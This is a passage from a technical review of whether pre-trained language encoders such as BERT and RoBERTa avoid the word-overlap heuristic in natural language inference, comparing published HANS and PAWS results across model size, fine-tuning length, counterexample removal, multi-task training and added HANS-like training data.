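Bhargava and colleagues describe the effect of size as a threshold. HANS accuracy did not improve from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, and where it jumps after that depends on the training program. The jump comes between BERT-base and BERT-large with Hugging Face's program, and between BERT-medium and BERT-base with their own. (Such differences between programs affect every comparison on HANS.) There is therefore unlikely to be a fixed number of parameters above which a model becomes robust.

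ALBERT is the clearest exception to any rule linking robustness to parameter count. ALBERT-base has about as many parameters as BERT-mini but scores 15 to 17 points higher on HANS. It reuses the same weights in every layer, so it can have as many layers as BERT-base, and vectors of the same width, with fewer parameters. Depth and width may therefore matter more than the number of separate weights. Bhargava and colleagues say only that ALBERT's weight sharing appears to be effective, and they didn't test depth and width separately.

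A model with more parameters can even do worse. *HUBERT Untangles BERT to Improve Transfer across NLP Tasks* (2019) added a layer to BERT that represents a word's role in the sentence separately from the word itself, which should help it tell subjects from objects. After training on MNLI, the enlarged model did worse than plain BERT on the non-entailed HANS pairs. It improved on these pairs only after training on other tasks as well, and both models' results varied widely from run to run.

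### Separate sentences and frozen weights

Architecture may still matter after pre-training. Bhargava and colleagues tested a "Siamese" version of BERT, which encodes the premise and the hypothesis separately. A small network then compares the two vectors, much as in SPINN. With BERT-base, this version scored 76.5% on MNLI and 51.3% on HANS, averaged over three runs of their own program. A single run with BERT-large scored 78.7% and 52.5%.

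A full-size pre-trained transformer lost its entire advantage on HANS when its attention could no longer pass between the two sentences. It also lost seven or eight points on MNLI, which put it in the range where every other model in the table also fails on HANS. The result shows that BERT needs to read both sentences together to do NLI well, but not whether doing so separately affects its use of the overlap heuristic.

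Another of their experiments kept the usual input but froze the pre-trained weights and trained only small added layers, called adapters, on MNLI. They reasoned that ordinary fine-tuning on flawed data might damage what the model had learned about language, and that adapters would prevent this. The scores below come from the Hugging Face program, with one run per adapter model.

| Model | MNLI, adapters | MNLI, full fine-tuning | HANS, adapters | HANS, full fine-tuning |
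|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 82.6 | 83.7 | 51.0 | 54.0 |
| BERT-large | 84.8 | 85.9 | 57.2 | 72.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 86.3 | 87.5 | 57.2 | 73.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4 | 90.3 | 75.9 | 80.0 |

Freezing the pre-trained weights made the models less robust. BERT-large and RoBERTa-base lost about one point on MNLI and around 15 on HANS. One run per model is weak evidence, but robustness fell in all four models. If pre-training alone made models resistant to the heuristic, freezing the weights should have preserved that resistance. Pre-training seems instead to prepare a model to learn something useful from MNLI, provided fine-tuning can change enough of the network.

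### How much text before a model uses what it knows

A model can represent a grammatical feature without using it to choose a label. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how much pre-training text a model needs before it does each. They pre-trained twelve RoBERTa models from random weights, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the released RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pre-trained on 30 billion words.

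The test consists of artificial tasks in which two rules fit the training data equally well. In one task, every sentence labeled 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and has "the" before "a", while sentences labeled 0 have neither property. A model could learn the "-ing" rule, which requires finding the main verb, or the rule about "the" and "a", which requires no grammar. Warstadt and colleagues then tested the model on sentences where the two rules give opposite labels. They built 20 such tasks by pairing four linguistic features with five surface features.

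Their score is the correlation between the model's answers and the labels under the linguistic rule, so it is 1 if the model always follows that rule and −1 if it always follows the surface rule. To make sure a model could use both features, they first trained it on each one separately and discarded the cases in which it failed.

Most models passed these controls, including many with little pre-training, although two of the linguistic features were hard for models pre-trained on fewer than 100 million words. But when both rules fitted the data, the models pre-trained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface rule. Only the released RoBERTa-base regularly favoured the linguistic rule, though it still often followed the surface one.

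Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a small share of the training sentences with counterexamples to the surface rule.

| Pre-training text | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic rule begins to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | More than 1%, if at all |
| 10 million or 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | Already partly wins with none |

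In one of the tasks, RoBERTa-base needed only ten counterexamples among 10,000 training sentences. This fits the HANS results well. BERT was pre-trained on 3.3 billion words, which falls between the two largest amounts, where the preference for grammar starts to appear. RoBERTa was pre-trained on more text and does better than BERT on HANS.

The experiment is limited as an explanation of those results. Warstadt and colleagues allowed smaller networks for smaller texts, so network size varies along with the amount of text. They also tested no model pre-trained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Recognising a verb form is much simpler than deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which they expect to require even more text. The results also varied by surface feature. Most models did not rely on sentence length, even without counterexamples, but they had a strong tendency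 to rely on capitalisation.

### Longer fine-tuning

Tu and colleagues' BERT-base did better on HANS than the original experiment's BERT-base, which they attribute to longer fine-tuning. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. They think this is because MNLI contains few counterexamples, and a model learns them more slowly than the other examples. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning BERT-base for more than ten epochs significantly improved HANS accuracy in all its settings. Its main experiments still used three epochs, to match earlier work.

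Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, measured reliance on the heuristic directly with a difference score:

HEUR = accuracy on pairs that fit the heuristic − accuracy on pairs that break it

A model that always answers "entailment" scores 100 − 0 = 100, and one that is equally accurate on both kinds of example scores 0. They used only the lexical overlap part of HANS and reported the median of six runs after one epoch and after six epochs. The last column below is the plain average of the two accuracies.

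| Model | Epochs | MNLI | Fits heuristic | Breaks heuristic | HEUR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-mini | 1 | 71.8 | 95.1 | 3.8 | 91.3 | 49.5 |
| BERT-mini | 6 | 76.0 | 63.7 | 35.3 | 28.4 | 49.5 |
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 | 50.5 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 | 59.4 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 | 75.3 |
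| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 4.2 | 96.0 |

BERT-base's score improved from 93.7 to 18.5, but a good part of that change came from new errors on the entailed pairs, where its accuracy dropped from 97.3% to 62.0%. Its average accuracy hardly moved. After six epochs it answered "entailment" for 62.0% of the entailed pairs and 56.5% of the others, so it barely told them apart. BERT-mini's score also improved by more than 60 points, while its average accuracy stayed below 50%.

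HEUR therefore means little without the average. On HEUR alone, BERT-base ranks ahead of RoBERTa-base after six epochs (18.5 against 21.2), although RoBERTa-base labels 87% of the pairs correctly and BERT-base 53%.

For the stronger models the improvement is real. Between the first and sixth epochs, BERT-large lost 8.5 points on the entailed pairs but gained 40 on the non-entailed pairs. RoBERTa-base gained 67 points on the non-entailed pairs and lost almost nothing on the entailed ones. RoBERTa-large got 81.4% of the non-entailed pairs right after one epoch, more than RoBERTa-base did after six, and its final scores on the two kinds of pair, 99.6% and 92.4%, show little sign of the lexical overlap heuristic. These figures cover only the part of HANS that Tu and colleagues' models found easiest. Tu and colleagues' BERT-base scored 75.8% on the same part, which suggests that BERT-base may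 still have been improving after six epochs, although the two groups also used different training programs.

Bandel and colleagues suspected that larger models already had an advantage before fine-tuning. To check, they ranked 3,000 sentences from new Wikipedia articles by the probability that several versions of GPT-2 assigned to them. They then measured the perplexity of BERT and RoBERTa on the most and least probable fifths. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts words, so lower is better. BERT-large was 4% better than BERT-base on the probable sentences and 15% better on the improbable ones. For RoBERTa, the differences were 8% and 33%.

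They infer that larger models handle rare patterns better after pre-training, and that this later helps them learn from rare counterexamples. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that the two skills are connected. Perplexity on the probable sentences was already about 2.4, close to the minimum of 1, so a larger model had less room to improve on them.

Larger models and longer training helped much less with paraphrase detection, which means deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. On pairs with nearly the same words, RoBERTa-large after six epochs got 94.8% right where the overlap heuristic works and 23.9% where it fails.

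### Robustness to new kinds of text

Hendrycks and colleagues, whose paper is often part of this debate, tested how well models handle text from a new source, not whether they rely on spurious correlations. They trained thirteen models on text from one source and tested them on text from another, across seven datasets. The models included bag-of-words models (which only count words), recurrent networks, BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. In one task, models trained to rate how similar two image captions are were tested on video captions. A recurrent network's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.757 to 0.383, while RoBERTa's went from 0.942 to 0.943.

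The advantage did not appear in every test. When the test data changed from short professional film reviews to long reviews by ordinary viewers, BERT-base lost 4.4 points of accuracy and BERT-large lost 5.3, while a convolutional network with GloVe vectors lost 3.8. BERT was still more accurate on the long reviews, at 87.5% compared with 81.0% for the convolutional network.

For NLI, BERT-base was trained on MNLI's telephone conversations and scored 81.4% on telephone pairs, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. The paper reports no earlier models for this test, so BERT's results can't be compared with theirs. More importantly, crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for all three genres under the same instructions, so the link between word overlap and entailment should hold in each of them, whereas HANS breaks it.

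The effect of size also differs between the two kinds of test. Larger BERT and ALBERT models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones on new kinds of text, but the large versions generally beat the base versions on HANS. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models with noise in the data and found pre-trained transformers less robust than traditional models. A ranking on new kinds of text or noisy data therefore can't substitute for a ranking on heuristics.

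### Newer encoders

Encoders have become more accurate on MNLI since RoBERTa. *DeBERTaV3* (2021) reports 90.6% for its base model, compared with 88.8% for the base versions of both ELECTRA and the original DeBERTa. It is harder to establish whether the newer encoders also rely less on word overlap.

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test, in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*. They fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, including two sizes of DeBERTa-v3, and averaged three runs of each. For each challenge set, they report the best score among models with at least 85% in-distribution accuracy. On HANS, these scores were 98.9% for lexical overlap, 71.2% for constituents and 70.3% for subsequences.

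The three parts of HANS are the same size, so no single model in that group can have averaged more than 80.1%. (The paper also gives 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which must be an error.) Bhargava and colleagues' RoBERTa-large had already reached 80 to 82%. On this evidence, newer designs and up to 13 billion parameters nearly eliminated errors on lexical overlap but did little to reduce reliance on the other two heuristics.

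Changing the training data may improve robustness more than changing the model. Gupta and colleagues also trained an 11-billion-parameter model on WANLI, a newer NLI dataset, and found no serious drop on any part of HANS, although the model's in-distribution accuracy was only 78.3%.

Plain BERT-base still scores about the same as it did in earlier tests. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning, with 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs. There appear to be no published HANS scores for ModernBERT or Ettin, two encoder families released since 2024.

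## How do pre-trained models learn to overrule the word-overlap cue?

Tu and colleagues argue that pre-training helps a model learn from the few counterexamples to the word-overlap cue in its training data. They reject the common explanation that pre-trained models are robust because they have seen enough varied text to extrapolate, that is, to correctly label kinds of sentence pairs that the NLI training data lacks. If Tu and colleagues are right, a pre-trained model that never sees a counterexample should do no better on HANS than ESIM does.

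### How many counterexamples MNLI contains

Tu and colleagues count 727 non-entailment pairs in the MNLI training set whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, or 0.19% of about 393,000 pairs. About 85% of the 727, or roughly 618, are lexical overlap cases, which leaves only about 109 for the subsequence and constituent heuristics together.

McCoy and colleagues had found only 261 such pairs in the same data. Neither paper explains the difference, but the two groups probably matched words differently, perhaps in how they treated capital letters, punctuation and contractions such as "don't". The 2,158 supporting pairs that McCoy and colleagues counted are less than 2% of MNLI's entailments, which suggests that their rule was strict. Of their 261 pairs, 133 have a negation in the premise that gives away the label, which leaves 128. If the same proportion applied to the larger count,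 about 360 of the 727 would remain.

In both counts, most counterexamples involve lexical overlap. The table below lists McCoy and colleagues' counts alongside the HANS accuracy that Tu and colleagues measured. Each pair is counted only under its narrowest heuristic.

| Part of HANS | Counterexamples in MNLI | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 189 | 75.8 | 88.5 |
| Constituent | 58 | 59.1 | 70.0 |
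| Subsequence | 14 | 52.7 | 63.9 |

Both models do best where MNLI has the most counterexamples and worst where it has the fewest, as Tu and colleagues' account would predict. But three categories are too few to establish a pattern, and the subsequence category includes sentences that people misread.

### Removing the counterexamples

Tu and colleagues tested their claim by taking counterexamples out of the training data:

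1. They took all the neutral and contradictory pairs in MNLI and calculated the word overlap of each.
2. They sorted these pairs from the highest overlap to the lowest.
3. They removed a growing share of the training data from the top of the list, fine-tuned the models on what was left, and tested them on HANS.
4. For comparison, they removed the same number of pairs at random and repeated the training.

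Removing training examples at random left HANS accuracy unchanged, but removing non-entailment examples with high word overlap lowered it significantly in every model. Once these removals reached 6.4% of the training data, most of the pre-trained models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, no better than the models without pre-training. RoBERTa-large seemed to tolerate slightly more removal than the others.

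The random comparison rules out a shortage of data as the explanation, but the experiment doesn't show that the 727 full-overlap pairs were responsible. The 6.4% of pairs removed from the 393,000-pair training set comes to about 25,000, and some 97% of those had only partial overlap. An invented example is "The nurse thanked the driver" paired with "The nurse thanked the pilot". Such a pair teaches a model that one changed word can matter, but nothing about hypotheses that reuse the premise's words in a different order.

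Removing these pairs also makes the cue more reliable, because nearly every high-overlap pair left in the training data is an entailment. Learning to use other features would therefore reduce training error even less than before. The drop on HANS could come from the loss of the 727 pairs, the loss of the other 24,000, or both. Removing only the 727 in one run and only the others in another would distinguish these explanations.

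Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) provide some indirect evidence in *Looking at the Overlooked*. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MNLI, then tested them on SNLI pairs grouped by word overlap.

| Word overlap in SNLI | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
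| 60% to just under 80% | 85.2 | 86.2 | 91.5 | 84.5 |

The heuristic shows up only at full overlap. As soon as the hypothesis contains a word that the premise lacks, BERT gets most non-entailments right. These models had trained on all of MNLI's partial-overlap non-entailments and still failed on full overlap, so partial-overlap pairs are evidently not enough to teach a model about full overlap. That makes it more likely that the 727 pairs mattered in Tu and colleagues' experiment, though it doesn't prove it. (Full-overlap non-entailments are also very rare in SNLI, so a few wrong labels could noticeably lower the scores in the top row.)

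Rajaee and colleagues also ran a removal experiment, which seems at first to contradict Tu and colleagues. They used a debiasing method that trains a model a second time on difficult examples, in this case the roughly 66,000 MNLI pairs that a simple bag-of-words model never learns or learns and then forgets. Further training on these pairs raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS from 29.3% to 55.9%. The result hardly changed when Rajaee and colleagues removed the full-overlap non-entailments from the 66,000, or when they removed all the non-entailments with at least 80% overlap.

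They conclude that counterexamples are not the main reason the method works. But before the second round, BERT had already had ordinary training on MNLI, apparently with the counterexamples included. It could have learned something from them then that the second round only strengthened. To contradict Tu and colleagues, the experiment would have to leave the counterexamples out of both rounds.

Results from Warstadt and colleagues more directly challenge the claim that models can't extrapolate. On their much simpler artificial tasks, RoBERTa-base often followed the grammatical rule without any counterexamples.

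### Why counterexamples take longer to learn

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to reduce its average loss, a measure of how little probability it gives to the correct labels:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct label of example i)

Here N is the number of training examples. An example adds almost nothing to the sum when the model assigns a probability near 1 to the right label, and a lot when it assigns a probability near 1 to a wrong one.

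Suppose that early in training the ordinary examples have an average loss of 0.3, while the model gives the correct label of each counterexample a probability of only 5%, which is a loss of 3.0. If counterexamples make up 0.19% of the data, they account for only about 2% of the total loss, and training mostly improves the model on other pairs. Later, when the loss on ordinary examples has fallen to 0.01, the same counterexamples account for over a third of the total. There is then much more to gain from getting them right. (These losses are invented, but the share of counterexamples is the one in MNLI.)

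Tu and colleagues observed this delay in BERT-base. They tracked the non-entailments with at least 80% overlap, a larger group than the 727. The training loss on these pairs fell more slowly than the average loss and took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero. On held-out data, accuracy on such pairs levelled off around the tenth epoch, compared with the fifth for all pairs.

Researchers usually decide when to stop training, or which version of a model to keep, based on in-distribution accuracy. If full-overlap non-entailments are as rare in the held-out data as in the training data, learning all of them would raise this accuracy by less than 0.2 points, and the accuracy of Tu and colleagues' models varied by 0.1 to 0.5 points from run to run. They therefore call for other ways of selecting models, but they chose the models in their main comparison by in-distribution accuracy, so the HANS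 scores they report may understate what those models could reach.

Longer fine-tuning doesn't always help, however. When Rajaee and colleagues extended it from 3 epochs to 20, BERT-base's score on HANS rose only from 63.9% to 65.8%, and RoBERTa-base's fell from 73.3% to 73.0%. Their BERT-base scored higher after 3 epochs than Tu and colleagues' did after up to 20, so delayed learning of counterexamples can't by itself explain why the two groups got such different results from the same model and training data.

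The word-overlap heuristic seems to come from fine-tuning. To test BERT before any NLI training, Rajaee and colleagues turned NLI pairs into fill-in-the-gap sentences, the task BERT knows from pre-training. They found no preference for either label, but a preference for "entailment" appeared after only a few training examples. It was weaker when those examples were balanced for word overlap. Bandel and colleagues report that models in other tasks also pick up the heuristic very early in fine-tuning and drop it later.

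### Paraphrase detection

If pre-trained models learn from counterexamples, they should gain less where the counterexamples are rarer or harder to learn from. Tu and colleagues tested this prediction in paraphrase detection by training their models on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), 364,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. The heuristic in this task is that two questions with the same words are paraphrases.

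The challenge set is PAWS, whose sentence pairs share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning. Its creators swapped words within sentences, or translated sentences into another language and back, then had people check the results. In an invented example, "Is it cheaper to rent in Paris or buy in Rome?" becomes "Is it cheaper to rent in Rome or buy in Paris?" The Quora version used for testing has 677 pairs, of which 28.2% are paraphrases.

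| Model | QQP | PAWS (Quora) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base from random weights | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 |
| BERT-base | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pre-training made the models better at ordinary question pairs but not at PAWS, where BERT-base scored below both ESIM and a BERT-base without pre-training. Most PAWS pairs are not paraphrases, so always answering "paraphrase" would score 28.2%, guessing at random about 50%, and always answering "not a paraphrase" 71.8%. All six models scored between 28.2% and about 50%. A weak model that answers somewhat more randomly would beat a strong one that follows the word-overlap cue closely, so ESIM's higher score doesn't mean that it understands word order better than BERT-base.

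Tu and colleagues think QQP has too few counterexamples for a pattern this difficult. They found 247 pairs with the same words but different meanings, which is 0.07% of QQP and less than half the proportion in MNLI. PAWS sentences are also longer than those in HANS, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2, and have deeper parse trees, with an average height of 11.4 against 7.5. Within PAWS, BERT-base and RoBERTa-base were less accurate on longer sentences and on those with deeper trees.

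To compare how quickly models learn the two patterns, the researchers fine-tuned them directly on the challenge sets, using up to 11,990 training pairs each from PAWS and HANS, and measured accuracy on held-out pairs as the amount of training data grew. Every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly, and the models struggled to reach about 90% even with all the data.

This confirms that PAWS is harder to learn, but we can infer little from the HANS curve about how many counterexamples a model needs in MNLI. HANS sentences come from thirty templates, so a model that has seen a few examples of each has seen every pattern in the test. The counterexamples in MNLI are more varied. In one, "a subcategory of accuracy is consistency" becomes "accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". Generalizing from such examples to the HANS templates is harder than generalizing from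 some HANS sentences to others.

### Training on several tasks at once

Tu and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn more from the same counterexamples through multi-task training, which trains it on related tasks at the same time. The datasets share one pre-trained network, and each has its own small output layer. For NLI, they added SNLI, QQP and PAWS to MNLI. For paraphrase detection, they added MNLI, SNLI and HANS to QQP. The training data in each case excluded the challenge set used for the test.

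| Model | Test | One dataset | Several datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | HANS | 62.5 | 68.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | HANS | 74.1 | 72.8 |
| BERT-base | PAWS (Quora) | 36.1 | 45.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | PAWS (Quora) | 42.6 | 51.7 |
| BERT-base | PAWS (Wikipedia) | 46.9 | 52.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | PAWS (Wikipedia) | 49.6 | 57.7 |

Both models made large gains on PAWS. On HANS, only BERT-base improved, while RoBERTa-large went from 77.1% to 75.7%. Tu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa already learns what it can from MNLI's counterexamples.

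BERT-base's improvement on HANS also came mostly from lexical overlap, where accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5%. Accuracy rose by only 2.8 points on constituents and 0.4 on subsequences. This again matches the distribution of counterexamples in MNLI. It is unclear how reliable the overall gain is, because the paper gives two different figures for how much the single-dataset runs varied on HANS, 3.4 points in one table and 0.2 in another. The larger figure is more plausible, since the variation within each part of HANS was as high as 4.9 points.

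The added datasets might have helped simply because they contain counterexamples of their own. For paraphrase detection, Tu and colleagues checked this by removing the full-overlap counterexamples from either QQP or MNLI during multi-task training of BERT-base. They compared each result with that of removing the same number of pairs at random.

| Removed from the training data | Accuracy on PAWS (Quora) |
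|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9 |
| 228 random pairs from QQP | 44.3 |
| 228 counterexamples from QQP | 38.2 |
| 727 random pairs from MNLI | 45.0 |
| 727 counterexamples from MNLI | 44.3 |

Removing 228 counterexamples, about 0.06% of QQP, eliminated 7.7 of the 9.8 points gained from multi-task training. Removing the counterexamples from MNLI had little more effect than removing random pairs. The other tasks therefore helped mainly by letting the model learn more from the few counterexamples in QQP.

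This is better evidence for Tu and colleagues' account than the removal experiment on MNLI, because they removed only full-overlap pairs, and far too few of them to change the training data much in other ways. But it concerns paraphrases, and only one model. For NLI, they left out whole datasets. BERT-base's HANS accuracy fell by 5.0 points without QQP, 3.6 without PAWS and 1.3 without SNLI. The ordinary question pairs in QQP thus seem to matter at least as much as the specially built pairs in PAWS, although the results varied by up to 3.7 points between runs.

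### Does the skill come from pre-training?

Tu and colleagues' experiments show that pre-trained models make better use of rare examples, but they do not show where this ability comes from. Bandel and colleagues speculate that it comes from pre-training. They found that larger models' advantage in perplexity over smaller ones was much greater on improbable sentences than on probable ones, and they suggest that larger models may be better at memorising many small groups of unusual examples.

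Their full results include smaller models, which help show whether the small difference on probable sentences was just a floor effect.

| Model | Perplexity, probable sentences | Perplexity, improbable sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 13.9 | 75.6 |
| BERT-mini | 5.6 | 31.7 |
| BERT-medium | 3.2 | 16.0 |
| BERT-base | 2.5 | 11.2 |
| BERT-large | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 2.4 | 14.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2.2 | 9.4 |

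From BERT-tiny to BERT-mini, perplexity fell by about the same proportion on both kinds of sentence (60% and 58%), so the larger model had no special advantage with rare patterns. Such an advantage emerges gradually as perplexity on probable sentences approaches its minimum of 1, which is consistent with a floor effect.

Perplexity on improbable sentences also tracks robustness poorly. It fell by almost 80% from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, yet Bhargava and colleagues found no improvement on HANS over the same range. RoBERTa-base has a higher perplexity on these sentences than BERT-base but is much more robust. This second comparison is unreliable because the two models split text into different units, and Bandel and colleagues suggest that a proper comparison would favour RoBERTa. Even so, there is little evidence for a general skill with rare patterns beyond the fact that larger models are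 better at both tasks.

Tu and colleagues report that larger models and more pre-training data added 5 to 10 points on HANS, and they use the word "marginal" only for PAWS. Bandel and colleagues nevertheless write that Tu and colleagues found only a marginal benefit from larger models and longer training, and contrast this with the consistent and substantial benefit in their own results.

Bandel and colleagues' own results on PAWS are modest too. RoBERTa-large scored 23.9% on the pairs that break the heuristic, only two points above RoBERTa-base, and its difference score was slightly worse, at 70.9 against 68.2. ELECTRA, another BERT-style model, gained more from size, going from 35.1% to 42.0%. The best of these models scored only 56.6% on PAWS as a whole. Size helps a great deal with the simpler pattern in HANS and much less with the harder one in PAWS, which explains most of the disagreement.

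A different account of what pre-training contributes comes from Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*. Suppose a word X₁ often but not always goes with a label Y, while the surrounding words X₂ always determine the label. A model that learns only from labelled examples tends to rely on the word, because a single word is easier to learn from than its whole context. But a model pre-trained to fill in hidden words can also estimate how likely the word is in its context:

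Π = P(X₁ | X₂)

Chiang proves that a perfect estimate tells the model at least as much about the label as the word itself does:

I(Π; Y) ≥ I(X₁; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. He also shows that Π is about as easy to learn from as the word. Pre-training thus gives the model an easy feature that depends on the context, so the word loses its main advantage, which was being easier to learn from.

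In a small simulation, Chiang gave a two-layer network a cue that predicted the label 96% of the time and a more complex feature that always predicted it. Networks without pre-training tended to get stuck at the accuracy the cue alone allows, and needed 1,953 training steps on average to reach 100%, compared with 857 for networks with pre-training. When the cue was no better than chance, pre-training made almost no difference (407 steps with it and 392 without). The networks without pre-training eventually learned the exceptions to the 96% cue, but much more slowly, which resembles what Tu and colleagues found in MNLI.

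The theory fits cues such as "not" better than it fits word overlap, because overlap is a relation between two sentences, not a single word that can be hidden. Chiang's tests on real data covered detecting hate speech and recognizing names in text, so they don't show whether the same mechanism helps BERT on HANS.

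## Does adding counterexamples or debiasing help BERT more than earlier models?

MNLI has so few counterexamples to the word-overlap heuristic that a model can ignore them with almost no loss of accuracy. Researchers have tried to change this by adding counterexamples to the training data or by giving more weight to those already there, as most debiasing methods do. Comparing how much each model improves shows whether BERT is better than earlier models at learning a general rule from the same counterexamples.

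### Training on HANS-like pairs

McCoy and colleagues used the thirty HANS templates to generate another 30,000 pairs, none identical to a pair in HANS, and added them to the MNLI training set. They retrained all four models from their original comparison. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | HANS average |
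|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 94 | 98 | 96 | 26 | 74 | 100 | 81 |
| ESIM | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SPINN | 92 | 100 | 99 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| BERT | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

ESIM went from 50% to almost 100%, gaining slightly more than BERT, which had started at 55%. A recurrent network with 4.3 million parameters can evidently handle every pattern in HANS. ESIM's poor result in the original test was due to its training data, not its capacity.

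Decomposable Attention, which does not use word order, still failed on pairs whose label depends on it. But it reached 100% on the non-entailed constituent pairs because a single word in the premise, such as "unless", "or" or "probably", is enough to identify the label.

With the extra pairs, BERT and ESIM each gained 0.3 points on MNLI, an ordinary NLI benchmark, while Decomposable Attention fell from 72.4% to 66.0% and SPINN from 67.0% to 63.9%.

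Perfect scores on this test mean less than they seem to, because the training and test pairs come from the same thirty templates.

### Patterns left out of training

To test whether the models had learned more than the templates, McCoy and colleagues trained each one five more times. Each time they left out six of the thirty patterns, three entailed and three not, and tested the model on those six. Every pattern was left out once. The averages below weight each pattern equally.

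| Patterns left out of training | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | SPINN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 non-entailed patterns | 21 | 35 | 34 | 56 |
| 15 entailed patterns | 60 | 71 | 64 | 73 |
| All 30 | 41 | 53 | 49 | 64 |

Training on one kind of counterexample helped BERT more than earlier models with other kinds. On non-entailed pairs with patterns not seen in training, BERT led the best earlier model by 21 points, compared with 6 points in the original experiment, when none of the models had seen any HANS-like pairs.

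A model can raise its average accuracy on non-entailed patterns just by answering "non-entailment" more often. Six of these patterns have a close entailed counterpart that was missing from the same training run, so accuracy on each pair shows whether a model can tell the two apart. Each cell of the next table gives accuracy on the non-entailed pattern, followed by accuracy on its entailed counterpart.

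| Pattern left out | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | SPINN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase after a noun ("the judge behind the manager"), words rearranged | 0 / 100 | 96 / 100 | 71 / 94 | 97 / 100 |
| Relative clause ("the manager who the tourists saw"), words rearranged | 0 / 100 | 4 / 97 | 2 / 100 | 84 / 100 |
| Clause under a verb ("said that" / "remembered that") | 0 / 100 | 0 / 94 | 5 / 98 | 98 / 43 |
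| Adverb ("probably" / "certainly") | 76 / 66 | 33 / 100 | 20 / 59 | 84 / 96 |
| Clause after a linking word ("unless" / "because") | 51 / 100 | 51 / 6 | 51 / 100 | 100 / 3 |
| Main clause beside it ("unless" / "although") | 78 / 78 | 100 / 78 | 100 / 78 | 17 / 97 |
| Average of both numbers | 62 | 63 | 65 | 77 |

BERT's most convincing success is on relative clauses. It got 84% of the non-entailed pairs right and lost nothing on the entailed ones, while the three earlier models still labelled nearly everything as entailment. Its result on clauses under verbs is less convincing, because although it scored 98% against ESIM's 0% on the non-entailed pairs, it got more than half of the entailed pairs wrong. Its 100% on clauses after "unless" is not evidence of success, because it also answered "non-entailment" for 97% of the clauses after "because".

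ESIM did better than BERT on the main clause of sentences with an "unless" clause. It correctly classified all of the non-entailed pairs and 78% of the entailed ones, whereas BERT still mostly predicted that the main clause was entailed. BERT's lead on these matched patterns is therefore smaller, but it is still 12 points ahead of SPINN.

Oddly, three very different models all have exactly 51% in one row and 78% in another. Perhaps all three relied on the linking word and so made the same mistakes, or perhaps the published tables contain an error. BERT's lead doesn't depend on which explanation is right. If ESIM had scored 100% instead of 51% on the clauses after "unless", its average over the 15 non-entailed patterns would have risen only from 35% to 38%.

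All four models scored zero on non-entailed passives when the training data included only entailed ones, and zero on entailed passives when it included only non-entailed ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT had learned to give every passive premise the same label, which would mean the added data had replaced one heuristic with another.

Something similar may explain the models' apparent success on subject-object swaps. BERT, ESIM and SPINN all got 100% of these right when swaps were missing from the training data, although they had scored between 0% and 3% after training on MNLI alone. But the same runs left out an entailed pattern with rearranged words, in which "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" entails "The judges saw the athlete". BERT got only 20% of these right, and ESIM and SPINN 23%. The models seem to have learned that rearranged words usually mean "non-entailment",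 which gives the right answer for swaps whether or not the model distinguishes subject from object.

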